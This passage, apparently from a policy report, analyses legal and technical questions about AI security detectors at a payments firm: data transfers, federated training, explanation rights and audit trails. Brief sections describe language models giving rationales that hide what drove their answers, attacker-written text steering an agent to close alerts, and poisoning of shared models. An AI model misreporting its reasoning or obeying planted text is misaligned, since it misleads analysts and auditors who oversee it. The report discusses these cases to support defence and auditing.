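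A second threat comes from the US Supreme Court, which held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework against companies, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), asked the European Commission to assess the consequences, noting that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Schrems's organisation noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn (noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026)). As of 19 November, Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it.

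Officials on both sides told a conference that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce argued that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that complaints first go through the company, an independent recourse body and arbitration (Duball). He described the system fairly but did not answer the objection that the FTC is no longer independent. The critics have the better legal argument on this point, though the CJEU may consider the remaining safeguards sufficient.

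If the US recipient's certification is active and covers the data, the payments firm may rely on the framework until the Commission withdraws it or the CJEU annuls it. The firm should have standard clauses ready as a fallback. CrowdStrike's agreement already provides for them if another transfer mechanism is needed.

The clauses would still be a fairly good fallback if the framework fell because the FTC lacked independence, since European authorities can act against the exporter. If it fell because of surveillance, the same problem would affect data sent under the clauses. The limits on US intelligence agencies and the means of redress rest on an executive order, as Verfassungsblog (2026) points out, and a president can revoke it.

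### US orders for data stored in Europe

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, criminal investigators with a warrant or other valid legal order can require communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. A US cloud company could therefore receive an order for telemetry in its EU data centre.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, though another GDPR rule may still permit the transfer. The EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, so a provider might have to choose which law to break. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said it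 had not happened.

The payments firm should require its suppliers to challenge doubtful orders and notify it where the law allows. Using a European host with no US parent would reduce the risk only if the detector's vendor and the model company are also outside US jurisdiction.

### Regional processing, keys and local models

Regional processing keeps both storage and analysis in the EU. AWS says customer data stay in the region the customer selects, except in a few services that transfer data, for example for service improvement, which customers can opt out of. Delay is not a serious obstacle, and keeping the data in Europe may even save a little time, because a signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back.

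Staff are the larger cost. Staffing one analyst's post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time people, before holidays and illness. Vendors often pass night-time alerts to colleagues in another time zone instead, which can count as a transfer of personal data to another country.

If only the customer holds the encryption keys, stored telemetry is well protected, because the host can hand over only unreadable data. But the detector has to read telemetry to analyse it. In 2021, the EDPB could find no effective technical safeguard for cloud services that need readable data in a country with excessive government access. The payments firm could encrypt old telemetry with its own key, but this would not protect the records the detector is analysing.

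A local model avoids the problem by running on the firm's own servers. The firm could keep the behaviour analytics there and still receive lists of malicious files from the vendor. It would lose little by not pooling its behaviour data with other firms, because baselines of normal behaviour are specific to its own staff.

Replacing the language model could make the tool less reliable at recognising attacks. In the test by Eilertsen and colleagues, Gemma 3, which companies can run themselves, recognised a real attack less reliably than GPT-5-mini, which runs on its supplier's servers. Current models may compare differently, so the firm should run the same test on its own past alerts before choosing.

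### Federated training

In federated training, customers improve a shared model without sending anyone their raw telemetry:

1. The vendor sends the current model to every customer.
2. Each customer trains it on its own telemetry.
3. The customers return the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's output.
4. The vendor averages the weights and starts again.

A common formula for the average is w = Σ(nₖ/n)wₖ, where wₖ are customer k's weights, nₖ is its number of records and n is the total. A customer with 3,000 records therefore has three times the influence of one with 1,000.

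Splitting training data among participants can cause only a small loss of accuracy. In *DÏoT* (2019), Nguyen and colleagues trained a detector on traffic from smart-home devices and tested it on machines infected with the Mirai malware. It detected about 96% of attacks with centralised training and about 94% when they split the data among 15 participants. Home devices behave much more predictably than office workers, though, so a detector for staff accounts could lose more accuracy.

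Federated training also creates new risks. The same research group later showed that an attacker who controls some devices can feed in small amounts of malicious traffic until the shared model accepts it as normal. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed how to reconstruct training images and text from the updates that participants share. Adding random noise to the updates or combining them before the vendor can read them reduces this leakage, but noise can make the model less accurate.

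Keeping customers' telemetry on their own servers during training does not settle who the controller is. The CJEU held in a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A vendor that designs the training and sells the resulting model could therefore be a joint controller with its customers.

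## How explainable must a detection be?

EU law requires firms to explain some automated decisions, mainly those that seriously affect a person, but it does not require a reason for every alert. Different people also need different explanations. An analyst wants evidence to check, while a customer locked out of her account wants to know what happened and how to get back in. Recent experiments suggest that explanations make people more likely to agree with a tool but do not reliably help them notice when it is wrong.

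### Four audiences

| Audience | Main EU source | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | AI Act Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk systems only | Output that the firm's staff can interpret, question and override |
| Person blocked | GDPR Articles 13 to 15 and 22; AI Act Article 86 | A clear account of how the tool used her data and why she lost access |
| Regulator | GDPR Article 58; the AI Act's documentation duties | Whatever information the authority needs for its work |
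| Developer | AI Act Articles 9 to 15, for high-risk systems only | No right to an explanation, but duties to test and document the model |

The most direct rule on explaining detections to analysts is Article 13 of the AI Act, *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it prescribes no method. Most detectors are not high-risk, and for them the GDPR has a similar effect indirectly. An analyst's review counts as human involvement only if the analyst can judge the tool's output, so a firm that relies on such reviews to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, needs alerts that its staff understand.

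A data protection authority can demand far more information than the person affected can, including test results and the model itself if it needs them. Developers need explanations mainly to check whether a model has learned an irrelevant pattern. For example, if every attack in the training data happened on the same afternoon, a classifier may learn to recognise the time instead of the attack. A list of the most influential features would show this.

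### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a firm that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 to tell people so in its privacy notice. The notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

The leading ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

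An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. To let her check the answer, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand either. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a firm cannot avoid giving one by arguing that its model is too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

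The payments firm therefore could not answer a locked-out customer with "our system detected unusual activity", because that does not tell her which data the system used. Sending her the vendor's technical manual would not help either.

If the lockout is too brief to count as a significant decision, she probably has no right to this explanation. She can still request a copy of her personal data, which should include the login records and probably the score, since the court treated CK's credit profile as data CK could access. The records may be more useful to her than an explanation of the logic because she can immediately spot a mistake, such as her phone being placed in the wrong country. But the firm normally has a month to answer, so a locked-out customer also needs a faster way to resolve the lockout.

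### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further details. Austrian law supported this argument by generally denying access to personal data if disclosure would reveal a business secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

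This is a sensible compromise because it doesn't require the vendor to publish its model or the person to take the vendor's word for what is secret. But it is slow, as the CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK had not received a proper explanation.

The payments firm is the controller, so it must explain a lockout even if the vendor keeps the workings of its tool secret. It cannot do this if the vendor supplies only a score. Its contract should therefore require the vendor to give the main reasons with each alert and to show an authority the rest on request.

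### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

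This right can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. Suppose a high-risk insider-threat tool flagged the finance employee as a likely thief, and a manager properly examined the evidence before suspending her. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply because of the manager's review, but Article 86 of the AI Act could still entitle the employee to an explanation.

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that it excludes safety components in critical infrastructure. If a detector built into an infusion pump disconnected the pump, the right would not help the patient, because that system is high-risk under a different part of the Act. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes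 that it matters only to the extent that the GDPR gives no such right.

The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants consumers always to receive meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them individually. Article 86 does not go that far. A customer locked out of a payment account cannot rely on Article 86, because the detectors that protect such accounts are not normally high-risk.

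artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But the high-risk rules for Annex III systems now start in December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

### Security laws that require no explanation

NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, HIPAA's Security Rule and New York's Part 500 do not require a detector to give reasons for an alert. These rules are about whether a company detects and responds to attacks, so an opaque tool that works well can satisfy them.

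Final incident reports under NIS2 and DORA must cover the root cause of the incident, such as a stolen password, but they don't have to explain the model's reasoning. If the detector itself caused the incident, however, as in the earlier example of the cloud company's 40-minute outage, the company would have to find out why its tool made the mistake.

### How the methods work

An inherently interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read, such as a short list of rules or a table of points that add up to a score. The limit of 100 files an hour is an extreme example. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe what the tool does. The other methods explain models that people cannot read, and their explanations can be wrong.

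LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the detector's score for each. It then fits a simple model that approximates the detector for inputs close to the original. *Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a log entry for a failed login by a nonexistent user called "admin", in which LIME would highlight words such as "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". Because the alterations are random, a second run may highlight different words.

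SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a score among the features that produced it, using a formula from game theory. For a model with d features, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. In effect, SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when feature i is added. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so most software estimates the result.

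A feature's Shapley value also depends on what replaces a missing feature. A login from a new country may contribute more to an alert if the replacement values come from office staff than if they come from frequent travellers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in this choice.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different verdict, such as "the tool would not have locked the account if the device had been familiar". The CJEU suggested giving similar information in CK's case. But a single alert can have several correct counterfactuals, so the firm has to choose which to give.

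A language model can also write a rationale in ordinary prose, either by putting a SHAP result into words or by explaining its own verdict. The second kind of rationale is much harder to check.

### A login that scores 0.91

Suppose the detector gives the finance employee's login a score of 0.91 and locks any account that reaches 0.80. SHAP divides the score like this:

0.91 = 0.05 (baseline) + 0.42 (new country) + 0.29 (impossible travel) + 0.15 (new device)

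The baseline is the average score of the logins used for comparison. "Impossible travel" means two logins are too far apart for one person to have made both in the time between them.

The analyst can see that location accounts for 0.71 of the 0.86 above the baseline, or about 83%. Both location features depend on the software's estimate of where her internet address is. If she was using a service that routes her traffic through another country, both could be wrong, so the analyst should check the location first.

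It is tempting to subtract a contribution to find out what would have happened without that feature. This can give the wrong answer. Suppose the model would have produced these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| New device | 0.20 |
| New country | 0.25 |
| Impossible travel | 0.12 |
| New country and impossible travel | 0.76 |
| New country and new device | 0.40 |
| Impossible travel and new device | 0.27 |
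| All three | 0.91 |

A new country adds 0.20 to the login's score when there is no impossible travel and 0.64 when there is. SHAP averages the two and attributes 0.42 to the new country. Subtracting 0.42 from the login's score of 0.91 suggests that the same login from a familiar country would have scored 0.49, but its actual score would have been 0.27. To find a reliable counterfactual, the firm has to run the model again with the changed data.

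The score also doesn't necessarily mean a 91% chance of an attack. In the earlier example with a million customer logins a day, only about 1% of flagged logins were malicious. The contributions show why the model gave a high score, but they don't show whether someone stole her password.

The finance employee would learn little from this breakdown. It does not tell her which two logins the tool compared, whether a person checked the result, how long the lock will last or how to contest it. A better explanation for her would be:

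> We locked your account at 23:00 because someone logged in from Canada on an unfamiliar device, two hours after a login from your office. Our software did this automatically, using login times, locations and devices. It would not have locked the account if there had been enough time to travel between the two logins. If both logins were yours, you can call the security team and an analyst will review the lock.

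The third sentence is correct because a new country and a new device would have scored only 0.40 without impossible travel. The message contains no formula, but it identifies the data, the reason and what she can dispute.

### Do explanations help analysts?

Early research in this field mostly tested explanations on models, not people. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2020) compared six methods on systems that detect malware or software vulnerabilities. One test removed the features an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Methods that used the model's internal workings generally did better than LIME and SHAP, which treated it as a black box. These results were useful for choosing a method that describes the model accurately, but they could not show whether explanations would help an analyst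 make better decisions.

Analysts say they want explanations, though not necessarily lists of feature scores. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants preferred concise evidence, context about their own organisation and clear next steps, and rarely mentioned using detailed feature graphs during an urgent alert. One manager wanted to know how the tool had arrived at its percentage. These opinions come from a sample recruited partly through personal contacts, and they don't establish which explanations help analysts.

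Records of actual use support a similar conclusion. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. Analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of the questions, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025). Most analysts wanted help interpreting commands or writing reports. But GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and staff could not give it confidential data, so it could not judge alerts well anyway.

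Experiments provide better evidence about decisions:

| Study | Participants and task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajhans | 12 analysts and 12 students, 16 simulated alerts each | Accuracy from 65% to 82%, depending on the type of explanation |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 people with AI experience, 20 drone-network alerts each | Accuracy of 62% without an explanation, 74% with a dashboard and 71% with a chatbot |
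| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, 3,735 case reviews | No reliable gain in accuracy, but higher confidence with some explanations |

The most encouraging results come from *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026). Participants classified alerts correctly 65% of the time when they saw the tool's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with a confidence bar plus an optional rationale. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took longest, at 21 seconds per alert compared with 17 for the written rationale, and participants found them the most demanding.

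Every condition in this study included an explanation, so the study cannot show that any of the four explanations is better than no explanation. Each result is based on only 96 judgements, and half the participants were students. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge alerts from a tool that was right 14 times out of 20. One group saw only the tool's verdict, another had a dashboard with SHAP values and counterfactuals, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same information. Both kinds of explanation improved participants' accuracy compared with the verdict alone.

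The improvement is less impressive given that always agreeing with the tool would have scored 70%, only four percentage points below the dashboard group and one below the chatbot group. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the tool's mistakes. When participants were initially right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer an average of 57% of the time without an explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

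Chatbot users may have trusted fluent prose too readily, as the researchers suggest. But the participants were not necessarily security analysts, and an analyst who sees hundreds of false positives a week may be more sceptical. The three-point difference in accuracy between the dashboard and the chatbot is too small to show which is better.

The largest experiment, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, used fraud cases and other risk data instead of intrusion alerts. Participants saw cases in random order, with one of the eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. None of the versions significantly improved accuracy or reliably shortened reviews, but the odds of participants reporting higher confidence rose by up to 58%. Common technical tests of explanation quality, similar to the one Warnecke and colleagues used, did not predict which explanations people found clear or which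 made them confident. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, so they had little commercial reason to want this result.

Based on these experiments, a firm has little reason to assume that a SHAP chart will make its analysts more accurate. The danger is greatest when a reviewer's approval is supposed to count as human involvement, because an explanation that persuades the reviewer to agree with everything defeats the purpose of the review. Security staff see this risk too. The 25 interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described a shift in concern from false positives to attacks that people miss because they rely too heavily on language models.

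The firm can test its tool's explanations by adding old alerts whose outcomes are known, including some the tool got wrong, to analysts' work. Half the analysts would see the explanations and half would not. How often each group catches the tool's mistakes matters more than how much the analysts like the display. The firm could also ask analysts to record their own view before they see the tool's reasoning, which makes it harder to defer to the tool.

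### Can a language model explain its own verdict?

The payments firm's new investigation agent would write a paragraph explaining each verdict. The paragraph may sound convincing but leave out what caused the verdict.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked new questions. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a separate test, the question itself suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks.

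Models that reason at length before answering can have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both studies used older models and mostly exam-style questions, so the rates for a current security agent could be very different. They still show that a written rationale can't be relied on to describe how the model reached its answer.

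The problem matters for security because attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads, such as file names or email subjects. If this text leads the agent to close an alert, the agent's rationale might cite the employee's normal working hours instead of the attacker's text.

A firm can check an agent's rationale by removing the evidence it cites and running the investigation again. If the agent cites an unfamiliar device but returns the same verdict without the device data, the device was probably not the decisive reason. Eilertsen and colleagues found that agents can give different answers to identical evidence, so the firm should compare, say, 50 runs with the evidence and 50 without it rather than rely on one rerun.

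For everyday use, linking every factual claim to the underlying record is safer. An analyst can check whether a login at 22:58 happened, even if nobody can be sure how much it influenced the model. Singh and colleagues likewise advise that investigation tools show evidence rather than recommendations.

### Does explainability make detectors less accurate?

A common objection to requiring explanations is that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand, so the requirement would lead to less accurate models that miss more attacks. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which used SHAP to explain an intrusion detector, calls this trade-off between accuracy and explainability "a fundamental challenge".

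The objection does not apply to SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals, because they leave the model unchanged. They take computing time, and their explanations may be inaccurate, but the detector catches the same attacks with or without them.

The possible loss of accuracy is a more serious concern for inherently interpretable models. In the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues, a model that combined many decision trees classified 81.1% of records correctly, compared with 77.5% for a single tree and 74.5% for a neural network. A more complex model is therefore not always more accurate, although these figures come from one dataset and even a single tree can be too large to read.

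Even a small loss of accuracy can matter for a detector that handles a million logins a day. If a simpler model wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless logins instead of 0.1%, it would produce about 500 more false alerts a day. The people affected by those alerts might reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

The firm can reduce this conflict by using different methods for alerts and lockouts. It could use a complex model to flag suspicious logins, but lock an account only if a simple rule also applies, such as a new payee added within ten minutes of the login. The firm could then clearly explain the immediate reason for the lockout, although it would still have to tell the customer that a model had flagged her login first. Rastogi and colleagues found that security staff were willing to accept less accurate tools if the explanations were relevant and supported by evidence. That preference should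 carry less weight than measured error rates, since much of the harm from a mistake falls on customers.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Security teams reasonably worry that attackers will use explanations to learn how to avoid detection. Someone who knows the exact threshold for an alert can try to stay below it, and the person asking why an account is locked may be the intruder.

But refusing all explanations mostly hurts innocent people. If 1% of flagged logins are malicious, refusing to explain withholds information from 99 legitimate users for every attacker. Attackers already know that security tools look at locations and devices, and they learn from the lockout that something gave them away. They would learn little more from a general reason, but precise thresholds and weights could help them considerably.

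The best answer is to disclose different amounts to different people:

| Recipient | What the firm discloses | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | The data used, the main reason in plain language and how to contest the decision | Confirm her identity through a separate channel first |
| Analyst | The full list of contributions, the underlying records and known weaknesses | Restrict access to people who handle the case |
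| Regulator or court | Thresholds, test results and the model if necessary | Mark confidential material and rely on the authority's duty of secrecy |
| Developer | Everything needed to find and correct errors | Remove names and other personal details where possible |

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covered trade secrets and other people's data but did not address information that could help attackers. The same procedure would probably work for that information too, because the GDPR's more general rule is that access should not harm the rights and freedoms of others, and other customers need the detector to keep working. But a firm cannot use this rule to refuse every request. It should give the person as much as it safely can and be ready to show the rest to an authority. California similarly lets businesses withhold details whose disclosure would weaken their security.

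Counterfactuals need particular care. Telling the finance employee that a slower journey would have avoided the lockout is fairly harmless. If the firm suspected her of stealing files, it would be unwise to tell her exactly how many she could have opened without triggering an alert. The firm could instead say that she had opened far more files than usual and show her the record of her own activity, which she needs in order to respond.

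During an active investigation, the firm may have good reason to delay disclosing some details, but it may not have the right to. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislation restrict people's rights, with specific safeguards, but a company's internal security policy is not legislation. The firm should therefore check which exceptions its national law provides before it withholds the reason for a suspension.

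Some protections work even when everyone knows about them. A thief who knows the firm limits staff to 100 files an hour still cannot take 400 in that time, and an intruder who knows staff use physical security keys still needs to get hold of one. The more the firm relies on such measures, the less it has to keep secret from the people it locks out.

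## What must an auditor be able to reconstruct?

An auditor should be able to work out from stored records what data a detector received, why it acted, what it did, who approved the action and whether anyone reversed it. None of the laws covered so far lists everything such an audit trail must contain. Even a complete trail does not prove that a block was justified, so auditors also have to check a sample of real outcomes.

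### The record of one suspension

Suppose the detector suspended the finance employee's account because of the login that scored 0.91. An adequate record would look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for this suspension |
|---|---|
| Input records | The original logins from the office at 20:58 and from Canada at 22:58, with device codes and time zones |
| Baseline | Her usual countries and devices, as the tool had stored them at 22:58 |
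| Versions | The exact model, rule set and playbook in use |
| Score and threshold | 0.91 against 0.80, and who set the threshold and when |
| Explanation shown | The text and contributions the analyst saw, and the message the employee received |
| Action | The command to suspend the account at 23:00, and confirmation that it worked |
| Approver | None before the suspension; the manager who switched on the playbook in March; the analyst who reviewed the case at 23:15 |
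| Reversal | Who restored access at 23:20, why, and whether the team marked the alert as a false positive |

The approver entry is easy to get wrong. If it listed only the analyst, an auditor might conclude that a person had approved the suspension in advance. This matters because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some decisions made solely by automated means.

Common logging rules cover only part of this. Card companies contractually require businesses that handle card data to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. It requires each log entry to identify the user, the type of event, the time, the origin, the data or system affected and whether the action succeeded. A log with those fields would document the suspension but not the score, the model version or the approver. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems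 to record events automatically, but it does not list those last three items either.

The vendor's investigation agent needs a longer record because it chooses its own searches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, the plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. The last two are hard to record reliably because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. The firm should at least store every search and its results, including searches that found nothing.

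### Approvals and claims that an auditor can check

An auditor should be able to tie each approval to a specific action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's interface logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim.

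When an analyst at the payments firm clicks "approve", the approval should specify the account, the restriction and its duration. The system that controls staff accounts should store the approval, so that the detector is not the only source.

Zhao also argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A firm's claim that "our analysts review every suspension" is too vague. The firm could instead claim that an analyst opened the login records within 15 minutes of every automatic staff suspension in November. One late review would disprove this. To support it, the firm would need records of a timely review for every suspension and evidence that its list of suspensions was complete.

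### Missing entries in an intact log

Many audit logs use a hash chain to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so the later hashes no longer match. But if a crash deletes the last five entries, the remaining chain still passes the check.

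In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions and stores each decision before announcing it. Shaw caused crashes, network failures and other faults in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the log. In a comparison where the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain of log entries still passed verification.

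The service also logged 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A log entry reading "suspend account" therefore does not prove that anyone lost access, so the record needs confirmation from the account system.

Saving each decision first limits speed. In Shaw's test on one laptop, the system could make about 58 decisions a second for a single customer. The payments firm's million daily customer logins average about 12 a second, so a similar design might be fast enough, though peaks could be much higher.

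The service could also refuse to act when it cannot save a record. This is sensible for an agent that issues refunds but risky for a detector, because an intruder could fill the log's storage and then steal files without being blocked. The payments firm should let urgent, short suspensions go ahead, record the gap elsewhere and alert someone. PCI DSS requires companies to detect and address logging failures promptly.

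An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the suspensions in the detector's log with the automatic suspensions in the account system. Each one should appear in both places. A suspension that appears only in the account system may be one the detector failed to record.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Frequent updates are the simplest obstacle. If the vendor has replaced the model twice since the suspension, running the current version shows only what the tool would do today. The firm needs the old version, or a contract that requires the vendor to keep it available for testing. The vendor may be unable to do so if the language model belongs to another company that has retired it.

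Drift, a gradual change in data or behaviour, can alter the result even if the model stays the same. The finance employee's 400 files gave z = 37 on the night. If her hourly average later rose to 60, with a standard deviation of 40, the same files would give z = 8.5. Storing the baseline with each suspension lets an auditor reproduce the original score with little overhead.

Language models are harder to replay. Many choose each word partly at random, though fixing the random seed, the number that starts this process, removes that variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that other variation remains because servers process requests in batches. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. With three significant digits, for example, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

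Such differences are usually too small to change the next word. But Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that once one word fragment differed between two runs, the rest of the text usually diverged quickly. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation has almost no effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. An auditor should therefore be able to replay clear cases more reliably than borderline ones, which are probably the cases people dispute.

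Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but cut the server's text output by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. When Gond and colleagues required repeatable output for one of 11 simultaneous requests, the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 word fragments a second. They propose checking only the requests that need to be repeatable, which would suit investigations that can end in a suspension.

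Repeatable output doesn't prove that a verdict was right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. A replay fails if the firm has deleted the login records or if the agent's searches now return different data.

For most audits, it is enough to keep the original output and search results and rerun the case many times. Gemma 3, for example, called the same attack "malicious" in 81 of 100 runs, so an original verdict of "malicious" would have been typical and "benign" would have been rare. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, similarly proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and explain any differences without relying on the agent's own account.

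### What 300 correct blocks prove

An auditor can also check whether the tool blocked the right people. Suppose a random sample of 300 automatic blocks contains no wrongful one. If p is the true share of wrongful blocks, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

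If a sample of 300 blocks contains no wrongful ones, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 blocks with no wrongful ones. One wrongful block in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This calculation depends on reviewers correctly identifying wrongful blocks. As in the earlier check on analysts, the reviewers should not see the tool's score. They should also use outside evidence, such as a travel booking or a call to the customer.

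A low average error rate can also hide errors that affect one group or one version of the model. If only 15 of the 300 blocks involved night workers and none were mistaken, the auditor could conclude only that the error rate for night workers was below about 18%. With 50 blocks from each of six model versions, finding no mistakes in one version would show only that its error rate was below about 6%. The auditor should therefore take larger samples from groups and versions that raise particular concern.

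A sample of blocks cannot reveal attacks that the tool missed. Sampling ordinary logins would not help much, because only about one in ten million logins left unflagged by the detector in the earlier example is an attack. Closed alerts are a better place to look. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, four of the five ordinary agent designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. An auditor should heavily sample alerts closed after empty searches and use simulated attacks to measure the remaining misses.

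### Keeping records and deleting them

Old logs help investigators and may help a suspended employee contest the decision, but keeping them also extends the record of everyone's routines. The main rules set different periods:

| Source | How long to keep records | Limit | Does it apply to the payments firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 12 months for audit logs, with the latest three months immediately available | None | Yes, for systems within the standard's scope |
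| HIPAA | Six years for required documentation; no stated period for raw logs | None | No |
| AI Act | At least six months for logs of high-risk systems | Data protection law can require a different period | Only if the detector is high-risk, from December 2027 |
| GDPR | No fixed period, but the firm must be able to demonstrate compliance | No longer than the purpose requires | Yes |
| CNIL's logging guidance | Six months to one year | Up to three years for some internal controls; longer for specific, documented reasons | As non-binding guidance for its French operations |

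Providers must keep logs for the period the AI Act sets only if the logs are under their control, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have a similar duty. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* covers logs from applications, not from network equipment such as firewalls, but CNIL's 2026 guidance on web-filtering gateways uses the same retention range, as Mondaq notes. To keep logs for up to three years for internal control, a company should show that misuse of the data would seriously endanger people and that it has documented procedures for investigating such misuse. It cannot justify the period solely by how long prosecutors have to bring charges.

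Assuming the payments firm handles card data, it could resolve the table like this:

| Record | Suggested period |
|---|---|
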